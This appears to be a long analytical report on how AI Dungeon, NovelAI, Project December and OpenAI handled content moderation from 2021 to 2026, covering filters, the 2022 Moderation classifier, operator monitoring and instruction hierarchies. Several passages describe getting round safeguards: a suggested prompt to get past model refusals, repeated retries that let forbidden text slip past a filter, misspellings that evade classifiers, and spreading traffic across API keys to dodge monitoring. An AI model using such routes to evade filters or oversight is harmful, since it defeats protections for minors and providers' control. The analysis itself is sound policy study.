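After the agreement, AI Dungeon used a different model to continue stories that Latitude allowed but OpenAI's filter labeled unsafe. For example, the filter could flag a scene in which a knight loses an arm during a siege. Earlier that summer, the game would have refused to continue the flagged story.

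Latitude expected fewer incorrect flags, though it published no figures, and Techdirt adds that the change would limit account suspensions. However, Latitude's own models took longer to respond, and the delay may have lasted more than one turn. If the filter checked the whole prompt, the severed arm would have kept triggering it until that passage dropped out of the roughly 1,000 tokens the game sent. At 100 tokens an exchange, subscribers who had paid for GPT-3 would have been using Latitude's models instead for about ten turns.

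After the agreement, Latitude's own policy still prohibited sexual content involving minors. But OpenAI's filter gave such content the same label as the severed arm, so both went to Latitude's models, and Latitude had to distinguish them. OpenAI apparently accepted this, which suggests that it cared most about what its own model wrote. The agreement probably did less for privacy, because OpenAI's filter had to receive a story to check it.

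Latitude also stopped reading flagged private stories that month. It says it did so because players objected, but it also says OpenAI had required the reading, so OpenAI presumably agreed to drop the requirement.

### Away from a single provider

Latitude then reduced its dependence on OpenAI. An undated Latitude roadmap, probably from late 2021, lists a new version of Griffin, one of the game's models, which Latitude had fine-tuned from GPT-J. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released GPT-J in June 2021. It had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but anyone could download it and nobody could withdraw it. Latitude was also preparing a new version of Dragon, the model for paying subscribers.

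The roadmap includes a tool that would show players the exact text the game sent to the model. In April, it would have let a player see that her prompt still contained a passage the model had written, which a filter could count against her.

By 2023 Latitude had changed its main provider. AI Dungeon's account of the affair does not name the new one, but says that the game no longer depends on any single provider. No single company can now shut the game down overnight, although Latitude still has to follow the rules of each provider it uses. The account also says that Latitude is stricter with its partners about data privacy, and that it parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice had led to decisions it now regrets.

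### How the Walls Approach works

Latitude calls its current moderation system the Walls Approach, and seems to have announced it in 2022. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the system blocks AI output that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several possible continuations for each player input, and if one fails the filter, the game can show another. If none passes, the player sees a message with suggestions for continuing. Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban the player, and nobody reviews the case.

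This fixes the worst fault of the 2021 system, because the game can discard the model's forbidden sentences before they enter the player's story.

Generating several continuations also hides many of the filter's mistakes from the player. If the filter wrongly rejected 5% of permitted continuations (an invented figure), a game that generated one at a time would interrupt the player once in 20 turns. With three continuations and independent errors, the filter would wrongly reject all three only once in 8,000 turns (0.05³ = 0.000125). The real improvement must be smaller because all three continue the same story, so a scene about a family could set off the filter every time.

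The method gives forbidden text more chances to pass the filter because it generates several continuations. Suppose a player steers the story so that every continuation breaks the rule, and the filter catches 90% of them. With one continuation, forbidden text gets through 10% of the time. With three, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The player can also keep trying, since failed attempts have no consequences. The Walls Approach protects innocent players much better than the 2021 filter did, but it needs a more accurate filter to stop determined ones.

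Latitude's 2024 help page *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that the filter for sexual content involving minors is not always accurate. A player who thinks it has made a mistake can press a button to send the story for anonymous review and continue. Latitude does not explain whether the filter keeps checking the story afterwards. If it doesn't, a player writing a forbidden story could get past the filter by claiming a mistake.

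Players can choose stricter limits for themselves. On the Safe setting the model avoids sexual, hateful and violent content, on Moderate it reduces such content, and on Mature it allows it for players who confirm that they are adults. Latitude compares the settings to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. When it introduced them, it used an outside company, Hive, to score players' text during the game. Latitude said that Hive would delete the text immediately and not train on it, and that nobody at Hive would look at it. Players could not check this, but the promise addressed the problem from 2021, when OpenAI's labelling vendor gave players' stories to a contractor.

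Some refusals now come from the models themselves, because companies train many newer ones to decline certain requests. A story may suddenly break off with an apology. Latitude tells players that this is not its filter and suggests retrying or adding an instruction such as "You are a writing assistant". It calls the refusal a hallucination, but that word usually means a made-up fact, and here the model is doing roughly what its maker trained it to do. Latitude, which enforced its provider's restrictions on players in 2021, now helps them get around some of the restrictions built into models.

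### The rules of April 2021 and 2026

The 2026 version of Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* applies to everything players post publicly. Private and unlisted stories made for personal use are exempt and subject only to the Walls Approach.

| | April 2021 | Private play in 2026 | Published content in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Forbidden | The model should not generate it | Forbidden |
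| Sex between consenting adults | Allowed | Allowed on the Mature setting | Allowed with the rating Unrated |
| Bestiality | Not named in the announcement, but blocked in practice | Outside the stated limit | Forbidden |
| Possible penalty | Account ban | None | Removal, a publishing restriction or, in serious cases, a ban |
| Human reading | Staff read flagged private stories | Only with the player's permission | Moderators decide disputed cases |

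Latitude has kept its central prohibition and still allows sexual content between consenting adults, as it promised in a statement that ActuIA reported in 2021. The main change is how it treats private stories. In 2021, the same filter and threat of a ban applied to both private and public stories.

The rules for published content now forbid many subjects, including incest, necrophilia, sexual violence, hate speech and the glorification of suicide. The rule on minors covers high-school characters, and a note that all characters are over 18 doesn't exempt a story if its setting implies otherwise. Wolfe, a player, predicted in 2021 that the ban would spread to other subjects, and it has, but only for published stories, not private ones.

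Software suggests an age rating before a player publishes a scenario, and the player can ask a person to check it. Players can also dispute moderators' decisions by email and petition against a publishing restriction. Most of the tools in Gao and colleagues' study offered less than this. Latitude reserves the right to change the guidelines without notice, but it keeps a change log. According to the log, it moved descriptions of characters' sexual attributes from one rating to another in November 2025.

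Latitude applies the same division between private and published content to Voyage, a newer product in which players create worlds. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* leave private worlds to the Walls Approach but bar explicit sexual content from published worlds, even when it involves only adults. Latitude could thus set a stricter rule for Voyage than for AI Dungeon without searching private play in either.

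According to AI Dungeon's account, players now rarely have problems with the filters. This is plausible given how the system works, but Latitude has not published an error rate or any figure for how much forbidden text still gets through.

### The players who left

Of the services AI Dungeon users moved to, NovelAI is the best documented. Its Discord server attracted thousands of people within days of the first filter. CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted NovelAI, dates the service's launch to late April 2021, when the team built a working prototype in two days. The public beta opened on 15 June. In a customer story about NovelAI's first three months, CoreWeave reports that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers.

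NovelAI's main model then was Sigurd, a version of GPT-J that the company had fine-tuned on novels and short stories. Players could load their old stories and continue with the same characters. According to CoreWeave, these characters had become almost like family to many players, who would have found it painful to leave them behind.

CoreWeave had an interest in making its customer look successful, and its numbers don't show how many of these people came from AI Dungeon. The option to import old stories suggests that a good share did. Even if all 40,000 did, they would have been a small part of the more than one million monthly players Latitude claimed in August 2020, though the figures are not comparable because the first counts accounts and the second counts active players. The 10,000 subscribers may have hurt Latitude more, since it also depended on subscriptions.

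Players who left AI Dungeon for NovelAI in 2021 gave up GPT-3 for a much smaller model. But after Latitude rebuilt Griffin, many of those who stayed were also playing on a fine-tuned version of GPT-J. The two services then differed less in their technology than in whether players trusted the companies that ran them.

According to AI Apps for Authors' *NovelAI*, a review site's guide for writers, a user's browser encrypts each NovelAI story with a key derived from the user's password, and the company's staff cannot read the stored text. AI Dungeon's encryption gives less protection against the company itself, because Latitude's own systems decrypt stories to send them to players' devices. Both services' models need readable text while generating a story. The guide recommends two of NovelAI's current models, Erato, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, and GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company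 Z.ai. Meta and Z.ai released their models for others to download, so NovelAI still doesn't need access to a closed provider's API.

### Project December without GPT-3

Project December also came back. Citing a 2024 news report, Spitale and Germani write in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) that it now runs on its own models and charges a small fee to simulate a dead person. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) lists it among real tools that people use to talk to simulations of the dead.

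Spitale and Germani don't name the models. Rohrer probably runs them or has fine-tuned them himself, as he did with GPT-2, because training a model from scratch to rival GPT-3 would have cost far more than a site like his could earn. OpenAI can no longer require him to filter or monitor conversations, which he refused to do in 2021, and it is unclear whether he now does either.

The same paper says that OpenAI cut the site off only temporarily, out of concern about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent. Neither claim fits the other evidence well. Nobody has reported that OpenAI restored Rohrer's access, and the site would have had less need for its own models if it had regained GPT-3. The word "temporarily" may come from confusing the site's return with a return to GPT-3. As for consent, the complaint in the emails quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge is that the product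 broke the use-case guidelines. The newsletter offers only a guess that OpenAI wanted to stop users from simulating the dead.

In 2020, Project December offered bots of every kind, and Barbeau's simulation of Jessica Pereira was an unexpected use. The site now advertises simulations of the dead. If OpenAI did want to prevent that use, the publicity around Barbeau and the cutoff may have promoted it more than the loss of GPT-3 hindered it.

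Rohrer also has many competitors. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public pages of 93 products, 29 of which create AI afterlives for humans. The others included static memorials, services for dead pets, and general tools for copying a voice or personality. Public information was thin for 82 products on consent, meaning who had the authority to create a representation, for 82 on how someone could object, and for 77 on deleting or exporting the data. One main coder judged mostly English-language pages without opening any accounts, so some products may have controls that they do not advertise. Pereira's family learned of her simulation from a reporter. A relative in that position would usually find little on these pages about how to object.

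### Whether a cutoff only moves the conduct elsewhere

These outcomes lend some support to the common objection that enforcement by a provider only moves the conduct to another service. NovelAI took in users who wanted fewer restrictions, and Project December resumed the business that OpenAI had refused to supply. Even under the August agreement at AI Dungeon, flagged requests went to Latitude's models instead of OpenAI's.

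But this evidence covers products and customers, not the conduct that the objection is about. Many people who left AI Dungeon had never written a forbidden story. Some had run into false positives, and others didn't want staff reading their erotica. CoreWeave's 40,000 users could include thousands of people who wrote sexual stories about children, or hardly any.

A little arithmetic shows what somebody would have to measure. Take the number of forbidden stories before an intervention as 1. Let *r* be the share that the old service still produces, *m* the share that came from writers who have moved elsewhere, and *k* how much those writers now produce compared with before. The new total is

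*r* + *mk*.

If the total across the old and new services is about 1, where 1 is the amount before the intervention, the conduct has moved without growing or shrinking. Suppose the old service still produces 20% of the original number of stories, and writers responsible for another 40% move and keep writing at the same rate. The total is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, a fall of 40%. If those writers instead produce two and a half times as much on a service without a filter, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.2, a rise of 20%. Both cases are consistent with what is known about AI Dungeon and NovelAI.

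Nobody knows whether stories that sexualized minors became rarer overall after the interventions, because nobody has counted them. AetherDevSecOps, the researcher who analyzed AI Dungeon's stories in April 2021, did not count such stories, so there is no baseline. NovelAI's encryption makes counting them on its service nearly impossible, and no one can count those that people generate on their own computers.

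The interventions may well have had some effect, because moving to another service takes effort and people with a passing interest often won't bother. In April 2021 the alternatives were also clearly worse than GPT-3, and GPT-J was still about two months from release. The lack of good alternatives also affected Project December, where Rohrer closed Samantha when only weaker models were left. The effect of losing access probably shrank as openly released models improved, and an operator who lost access today would find a good replacement much sooner.

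The objection that enforcement pushes writers to other services also doesn't defeat every argument for it. If OpenAI wanted to keep its own model from writing sexual stories about children, it could succeed even if every writer found another service. The objection is stronger if OpenAI wanted to reduce the total number of such stories, and stronger still when oversight is considered. OpenAI found the stories on AI Dungeon because the text passed through its API, and it could make Latitude respond. It can't see or influence what someone writes with GPT-J at home.

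## From approving each product to monitoring all of them, late 2021 to 2022

In 2022 OpenAI came to rely on checking text as it passed through the API to enforce its rules. In November 2021 OpenAI still had to approve a product before the operator could release it to the public. A year later, operators could launch without telling OpenAI what they had built.

### What each change let an operator do

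OpenAI recorded most of the steps in the change log of its usage policies, and announced the end of the waiting list separately.

| Date | Change | What an operator could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | New content guidelines; "use case guidelines" become "usage guidelines" | Look up which kinds of text OpenAI forbade, as well as which kinds of product |
| 18 November 2021 | End of the waiting list | Sign up and start building at once, but not launch without approval |
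| 19 January 2022 | Simpler rules for copywriting and article tools | Follow shorter rules when building a writing tool |
| 9 March 2022 | Rules reorganized as "App Review" | Apply for approval, probably on a shorter form |
| 7 June 2022 | Rules sorted by type of application | Find the requirements for its own type of product |
| 25 October 2022 | End of waiting for approval | Launch straight after submitting the form |
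| 9 November 2022 | End of registration | Launch without submitting anything |

The March and June revisions seem to have been mostly editorial. Each has a single line in the log, with no mention of OpenAI allowing new kinds of products.

OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, which mattered more because developers in supported countries no longer needed an invitation to try GPT-3, or a borrowed login like the one Jason Rohrer had used for Project December. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the unsupported countries.

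The October 2022 change let operators launch at their own risk. On a form that probably dates from those weeks, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. It had dropped its 2021 request that operators demonstrate an inappropriate input. Operators had to confirm that they complied with the policy and were sending end-user IDs, codes that distinguish one user from another. With these, OpenAI could tell whether a hundred violations came from one person or a hundred, and operators could block only the people responsible.

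Developers in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* liked the speed of the new process, since approval had involved long delays. But one worried about spending months on an app and learning only after its release that they had misunderstood the rules. Another suggested that OpenAI offer approval in principle before launch.

Two weeks later OpenAI dropped the form too. In *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a developer quoted OpenAI's explanation that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse better "while reducing up-front friction for developers".

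### The ban on adult content

The content guidelines of November 2021 covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political influence, spam, deception and malware. They prohibited API users from knowingly generating such content or knowingly allowing others to generate it. Because the rule applied only to knowing violations, it protected operators from blame for what they could not have foreseen, but it also gave them a reason not to look closely at what their users wrote.

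Adult content meant anything intended to arouse sexual excitement, apart from sex education and wellness. OpenAI said its system couldn't yet reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable use, and it intended to allow some of this content later. James Kobielus, an analyst whom AIwire interviewed, called the ban "a bit overbroad" and pointed out that censors had once banned *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for similar reasons. His objection applies better to the filter than to the ban's wording, because a reader may decide that Joyce didn't intend to arouse, but a filter processes only the text.

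Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in spring 2021, links the company's ban on erotic uses to a case that was almost certainly AI Dungeon. In a 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he recalls a prominent customer whose text-based role-playing game kept producing sexual fantasies, including some about children. OpenAI imposed the ban after months of debate. Adler doesn't name the game, but he cites an analysis that found more than 30% of players' conversations explicit, which matches the 31.4% that the security researcher AetherDevSecOps calculated for AI Dungeon. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports a similar account from his interview with Wired.

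Adler also recalls that the model sometimes started the sexual content itself, which supports Latitude's claim that it banned players for text they had not written. His reason for the ban on erotica differs from the one OpenAI published. He says the main worry was how attached users became to chatbots, and what volatile sexual exchanges might do to people with poor mental health. The two reasons are compatible, since a company that can't tell which users are at risk may well restrict everyone. But Adler was writing four years later, in an essay against OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, so he may have given more weight to the reason that suited his argument.

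The November guidelines also banned sex between consenting adults, which Latitude allowed. If these guidelines are the policy change that AI Dungeon describes in its own account, OpenAI went much further than prohibiting sexual content involving minors. Neither Adler nor Latitude connects the game with the end of the waiting list or of prior approval, and OpenAI's announcements don't connect any of the changes with Project December.

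### What OpenAI said it had learned

By March 2022 OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It also said it had ended the waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many cases it had missed or how many of those it stopped had done nothing wrong. It was considering publishing statistics on safety incidents that year.

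OpenAI's experience with capping output length is a better argument for monitoring. The company found that the caps did little to reduce violations, and it came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. Reviewers could hardly have learned this from application forms.

OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first treated the model as an internal research project. This makes Latitude's claim about unsafe data in the base model more credible. For later models, OpenAI used its own classifiers to remove toxic text before training, which reduces the problem for every operator.

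OpenAI reported that erotic output was correlated with misuse. People who write erotica may be more likely to break other rules, but OpenAI had counted erotica as a violation of its rules since November, so some of the correlation may be true by definition.

### How the 2022 classifier learned

OpenAI had been testing filters for particular kinds of content with some customers since at least November 2021. In August 2022, it gave every API developer free use of a new classifier, the Moderation endpoint (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). An operator could send it a passage and get an assessment for each category of content.

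*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* explains how it worked. OpenAI took a GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each of these categories:

- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- hateful content
- hateful content that threatens or calls for violence
- violence
- extremely graphic violence
- self-harm
- harassment (not yet available to developers at launch)

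Labellers used finer distinctions, separating sexual content involving minors from depictions of other acts that could be illegal in real life, ordinary erotica, and permitted material such as medical text. Unlike the earlier content filter, the new classifier let an operator block sexual content involving minors while allowing erotica between adults, but OpenAI had already banned both by the time it released the classifier. OpenAI also didn't support using the endpoint on text from other companies' models, so under those terms it couldn't help Latitude check stories written by Latitude's own models.

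The hardest part was finding examples of rare content to train on. OpenAI sent labellers random passages, high-scoring passages, and passages with scores near 0.5. It chose the last group because the classifier was least certain about them, so human labels for them would improve it most.

The researchers tested this method against purely random selection, starting with 6,000 labelled public texts and running three rounds of each. In every round, the classifier scored 500,000 passages from customers' traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. Sexual content involving minors made up 0.24% of the passages chosen at random and 2.42% of those chosen by this method, or about 14 examples compared with 145 over three rounds. People therefore have to read far less to find the same number of violations with this method, although software has to scan much more text.

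OpenAI then had to check the labels. In each category, auditors reviewed ten passages that a labeller had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored as more likely than not to be undesired. Overall agreement between labellers and auditors would have been a poor measure, because about 97% of random passages were harmless, so a labeller who marked everything harmless would have agreed with the auditor about 97% of the time.

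The researchers also searched for labelling mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other. They audited some of the passages where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed passages.

### What the classifier could and could not judge

OpenAI measured performance with two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking passages that the classifier flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. The researchers combined the two into the area under the precision–recall curve,

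∫₀¹ *P*(*r*) d*r*,

where *P*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. This is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of violations in the test data.

On a test set of public text, the classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content but only 0.76 for sexual content involving minors, the category at issue in the AI Dungeon dispute. Google's Perspective API, a rival moderation tool, scored 0.87 on its nearest equivalent to sexual content and had no category for sexual content involving minors.

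The researchers also tested on customers' traffic, using classifiers trained on three sets of data.

| Training data | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.698 | 0.592 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.726 | 0.779 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled passages from customers | 0.943 | 0.911 |

The labelled passages improved both scores considerably, which supports OpenAI's case for having people read some real traffic. But for sexual content involving minors, synthetic texts alone produced more than half of the total improvement. OpenAI also tried training the classifier on 100,000 unlabelled customer passages along with the public texts, so that it relied less on features peculiar to public text. This raised the score for the same category from 0.592 to 0.759. OpenAI could therefore have got a good part of the benefit without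 anyone reading players' stories.

The figures for that category are rough. The test set had about 5,500 passages, and if these were a random sample, only about a dozen would have involved minors. A score of 0.91 also does not mean that 91% of flags would be right in a game like AI Dungeon. If violations are rarer there than in the test data, a smaller share of flags would be right, as in the invented example of 3,270 daily flags.

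Still, the classifier could take into account how a passage used its words, which a word list cannot do. The training data included a call to kill all immigrants and a warning that threatening to do so leads to jail. The two sentences use mostly the same words, but people had labelled only the first as hateful. A classifier trained on such pairs would probably also not flag a sentence about turning on an eight-year-old laptop as sexual, though the paper doesn't test this kind of sentence.

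The model sometimes learned to react to particular words, much as a word list would. One version treated the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. Other versions gave high hate scores to text with a hash sign, which was common in the hateful tweets they were trained on. The researchers reduced such errors with synthetic sentences that applied the same insult to either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. Some bias remained, and the word "her" could still raise a passage's sexual score.

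Determined users could evade the classifier by misspelling words or putting spaces between letters. Only about 5% of its training data was in languages other than English, a weakness that OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* claims to have reduced in a later version based on GPT-4o. The way OpenAI defined its categories also made fiction difficult to moderate. "I will kill you" counted as violent, so an adventure game would have triggered that category constantly, although the paper concedes that the same sentence may be acceptable in a story.

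The researchers say that OpenAI obtained consent from every customer whose data it used, and that customers could opt out. The customers were the operators, so whether players had agreed depended on what their operator had told them. Latitude says that in 2021 it didn't know OpenAI was sharing stories with labellers.

### The principles of June 2022

In June 2022, OpenAI published *Best practices for deploying language models* with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other companies that sold access to language models. The three companies said providers should publish and enforce rules against misuse, test models and document their weaknesses, and share what they learn. They also said providers should hold labelling vendors to clear standards, for example by making sure that labellers can decline a task.

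Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those that welcomed the document, but it was not binding. It listed enforcement tools that providers could choose from, including rate limits, filters, approval before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. It didn't recommend that providers warn operators before a cutoff, give them a way to appeal, or tell users who might read their text, though the lack of each had caused trouble in 2021.

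Signatories could apply the principles very differently. AI21 Labs' undated *Usage Guidelines*, for example, let operators launch without approval if they follow some mechanical rules. An app with more than 100 monthly users must let them report harmful text. Every prompt must also contain at least 60 characters written by the operator, which prevents operators from reselling the bare model.

Operators can easily tell whether they comply with the 60-character rule, which was not true of OpenAI's old demand for sufficient guardrails. But the rule constrains very little. Rohrer could have met it on Project December by placing one fixed sentence about a conversation before each user's description of a bot, without making the bots any less open-ended.

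### How a provider can monitor its operators

OpenAI gave few details of the monitoring that replaced registration. Candid.Technology reported in March 2023 that OpenAI was moving to a mostly automated system because its monitoring had improved significantly, although according to OpenAI's log, registration had ended four months earlier. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a similar mix of automation and human review. Software counts violations by users and customers, and triggers action or a review when the count passes a threshold. People decide borderline cases and audit the classifiers.

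Before GPT-3 went on sale, researchers at the University of Cambridge had worked out how such monitoring might work. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the content of a request and its response from metadata, such as the time, size and sender. Providers already collect much of the metadata because they charge by use.

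Their main example is face recognition. A customer that sends a very large number of requests, or images with many different faces, may be running mass surveillance. A provider can look for such signs if it knows which kinds of misuse concern it. It can also look for customers who depart from their own past behavior or from that of similar customers, which may reveal kinds of misuse it hasn't thought of. Either sign is only a reason to investigate. In a 2021 conference poster, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues add that providers should consider how customers might evade each check and how long to keep the records.

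OpenAI could have noticed Project December from metadata alone, because an account that suddenly carries hundreds of long conversations does not look like one developer experimenting. AI Dungeon's metadata would have looked normal for a popular game, so OpenAI had to examine the stories.

Javadi and colleagues explain that examining content creates legal problems in Europe. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive personal data, including information about a person's sex life, and a provider may need that person's explicit consent to process it for monitoring. But the provider may not know whose data it has until it has looked. A provider that finds illegal material may lose legal protection if it doesn't act, so it could be tempted to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 reduced that temptation by protecting intermediaries that investigate voluntarily and in good faith,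 though it isn't clear whether a company selling access to a language model counts as an intermediary.

### Review before launch and monitoring after it

| | Review before launch | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time for each product | Computing and staff time that grow with the amount of text |
| Speed | Good products wait, and bad ones may never open | Good products open at once, and bad ones run until the provider notices |
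| Privacy | The provider sees a form and a demonstration | Software checks users' text, and people may read some of it |
| Failures it misses | What users do later, and products that nobody submits | Harm that doesn't show in the text, and rare violations |

Monitoring was the only realistic way to find the stories on AI Dungeon, because no demonstration would have included them. Reviewing a product works better when its purpose is harmful. For example, a company might sell software that writes letters to politicians from invented citizens. Each letter may look like somebody's sincere opinion, and a classifier would pass it, but a reviewer who asks what the product is for has a good chance of discovering its purpose, unless the operator lies.

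How quickly monitoring works depends on how much text the provider checks. If its software checks a share *q* of requests and recognizes a share *s* of the violations among them, the average number of violations up to and including the first one it catches is

1/(*qs*).

With invented figures of *q* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.9, this is about 111. A game with 300 violations a day would reach that number in roughly nine hours, while a small site with one a week would take more than two years. Checking every request would reduce the number to about 1.1 for both, but the software would then examine everything users wrote.

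An operator can also make monitoring harder by spreading its traffic across many accounts. In the forum thread about the end of registration, developers asked whether they could offer apps where each user supplies their own OpenAI key, the code that identifies an account, but nobody was sure. Requests from such an app reach OpenAI under many accounts, so a problem with the product can look like scattered violations by unrelated customers. One participant suggested that OpenAI could still notice many keys being used from a single internet address.

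The change was an improvement for most products. A furniture shop's service bot gained little from a review, and its operator no longer had to wait for one. The case is weaker for open-ended chatbots and games. Their operators could now attract thousands of users before learning that OpenAI objected, and those users could become attached to a bot that then disappeared. OpenAI could have kept an optional review for these products, much like the approval in principle that the forum developer wanted. Few operators would have used it, so it would have taken far less work than reviewing every product.

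## Operators' permissions and later cutoffs, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI stopped reviewing products before launch, it could still monitor API traffic and train the model to refuse certain instructions, whoever gave them. GPT-3 was poorly suited to such training because it received a single stretch of text in which Latitude's additions, the player's words and the model's own earlier sentences all looked alike. In March 2023 OpenAI added chat models to its API. These accept the operator's instructions and the user's messages as separate, labelled parts, and can learn to give them different weight.

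### How the model ranks its instructions

OpenAI sets out the ranking in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, first published in 2024. It calls the ranking the chain of command and operators "developers". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets limits in the Spec and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

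OpenAI's Model Spec assigns a level of authority to every rule and instruction. *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which no operator or user can override, from a larger set of defaults. For example, a hard rule prohibits the model from helping someone make a bomb. But if a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should generally do so, because the Spec's policy against abuse has less authority than the user's request.

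OpenAI rewrote much of the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Only the Spec can contain rules at the highest level, called root. Users can override user-level principles by asking explicitly, and context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines.

Suppose the operator of a detective game instructs the model to narrate a theft in Venice, keep the violence mild, and not name the thief before the last chapter. A player types that the game's makers have changed their minds and want the thief named now. The model should keep the secret, because she has only a user's authority, whatever she claims. If she asks for shorter chapters, the model should write them, because that doesn't conflict with the operator's instructions. If the plot includes a bomb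 that opens a vault, the model should not give working instructions for making it, whether the player or the operator asks.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its model, Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a crucial role in Claude's training, names three "principals" whose requests Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, for example by allowing violence in a fiction service. They can also restrict what Claude does or let users change its behavior, though they can't give users more permissions than they have themselves. Even where an operator has allowed violent fiction, Claude can hold back if the user appears to be a minor.

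Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, which relies on rules of action, and Anthropic, which relies on the model's character. Rules are easier for operators to plan around. A model that uses its own judgment may refuse something the operator was allowed to enable, but it may also handle a case that the rules don't cover. The contrast is one of degree, since OpenAI also wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction, and Anthropic also has a few absolute prohibitions.

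Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which can differ from what the models do. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not fully reflect the October 2026 Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

OpenAI's usage policies, which bind operators and users, are a separate document. An operator can break them without the model refusing anything. OpenAI announced the current version a month before it took effect on 20 November 2026, which gave operators some time to adapt. OpenAI still reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. This standard is about as vague as the "insufficient guardrails" of 2020, but operators can now appeal.

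### Minors and adult fiction

| | Fixed by the provider | Open to the operator | Open to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Forbidden, including in fiction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adult fiction | Limits on sexual violence, and protections for minors | Whether to offer explicit scenes, and how explicit | Milder text, or stronger text if the operator allows it |
| Companion personas | Protections for minors, and no deceptive use of real people | The character's name, manner and subjects | The conversation, and the character if the operator allows it |

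The February 2025 Spec prohibited sexual content involving minors under any circumstances, "whether fictional or real". It allowed non-graphic discussion in sex education and in people's accounts of abuse they had suffered, if the model kept a factual tone. CabbieCat, the AI Dungeon player who used the game to deal with childhood abuse, could have told a model following these rules what happened. The exception would not have covered pausing and rewriting a scene, which CabbieCat valued in the game.

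OpenAI's current usage policies forbid sexualizing children, and the company reports apparent child sexual abuse material and related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Besides risking their accounts, as AI Dungeon players did in 2021, people who break the rule today may come to the attention of the police. The policies do not specify whether OpenAI would report an entirely fictional story.

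OpenAI has, by contrast, loosened its rules on adult fiction. In November 2021 it banned anything intended to arouse, but said it hoped to allow some later. The February 2025 Spec still barred the model from producing erotica, except in creative and other contexts where it was appropriate. Because the exception depends on context, *ChatGPT Bows To Pornographers In New OpenAI Update*, a hostile Fandom Pulse blog post that quotes these clauses, goes too far in taking it as permission to write pornography. A sex scene in a novel is more likely to qualify than a request for erotica with no story around it.

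The usage policies of November 2026 do not list erotica between consenting adults as a forbidden use. They forbid sexual violence without specifying whether this covers a novel in which a character commits a rape. They also forbid exposing minors to sexual content, so an operator that wants to offer explicit fiction to adults has to know who its users are, which was not OpenAI's main concern in 2021.

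### The 2024 ban on romantic GPTs

OpenAI's treatment of companion bots changed in a similar way. In January 2024 it opened a store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people make by writing instructions. Anyone could now become a small operator without programming or paying for API access, and many people would want to make a chatbot girlfriend or boyfriend.

On 10 January OpenAI reorganized its policies into universal rules and rules for particular services. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that the store's rules banned GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities". They also banned profanity in a GPT's name and graphic violence in its logo. Makers could not misrepresent a GPT's purpose or aim it at children under 13. The penalties, all much milder than a cutoff, included warnings, limits on sharing,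 and exclusion from the store or from earning money through it.

The ban applied to a GPT's purpose, so OpenAI could enforce it fairly easily against one called "Your Loving Girlfriend" but less easily against one called "Evening Conversation Partner" that flirted when asked. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2021, when its chatbot rules depended on whether a bot was meant for companionship.

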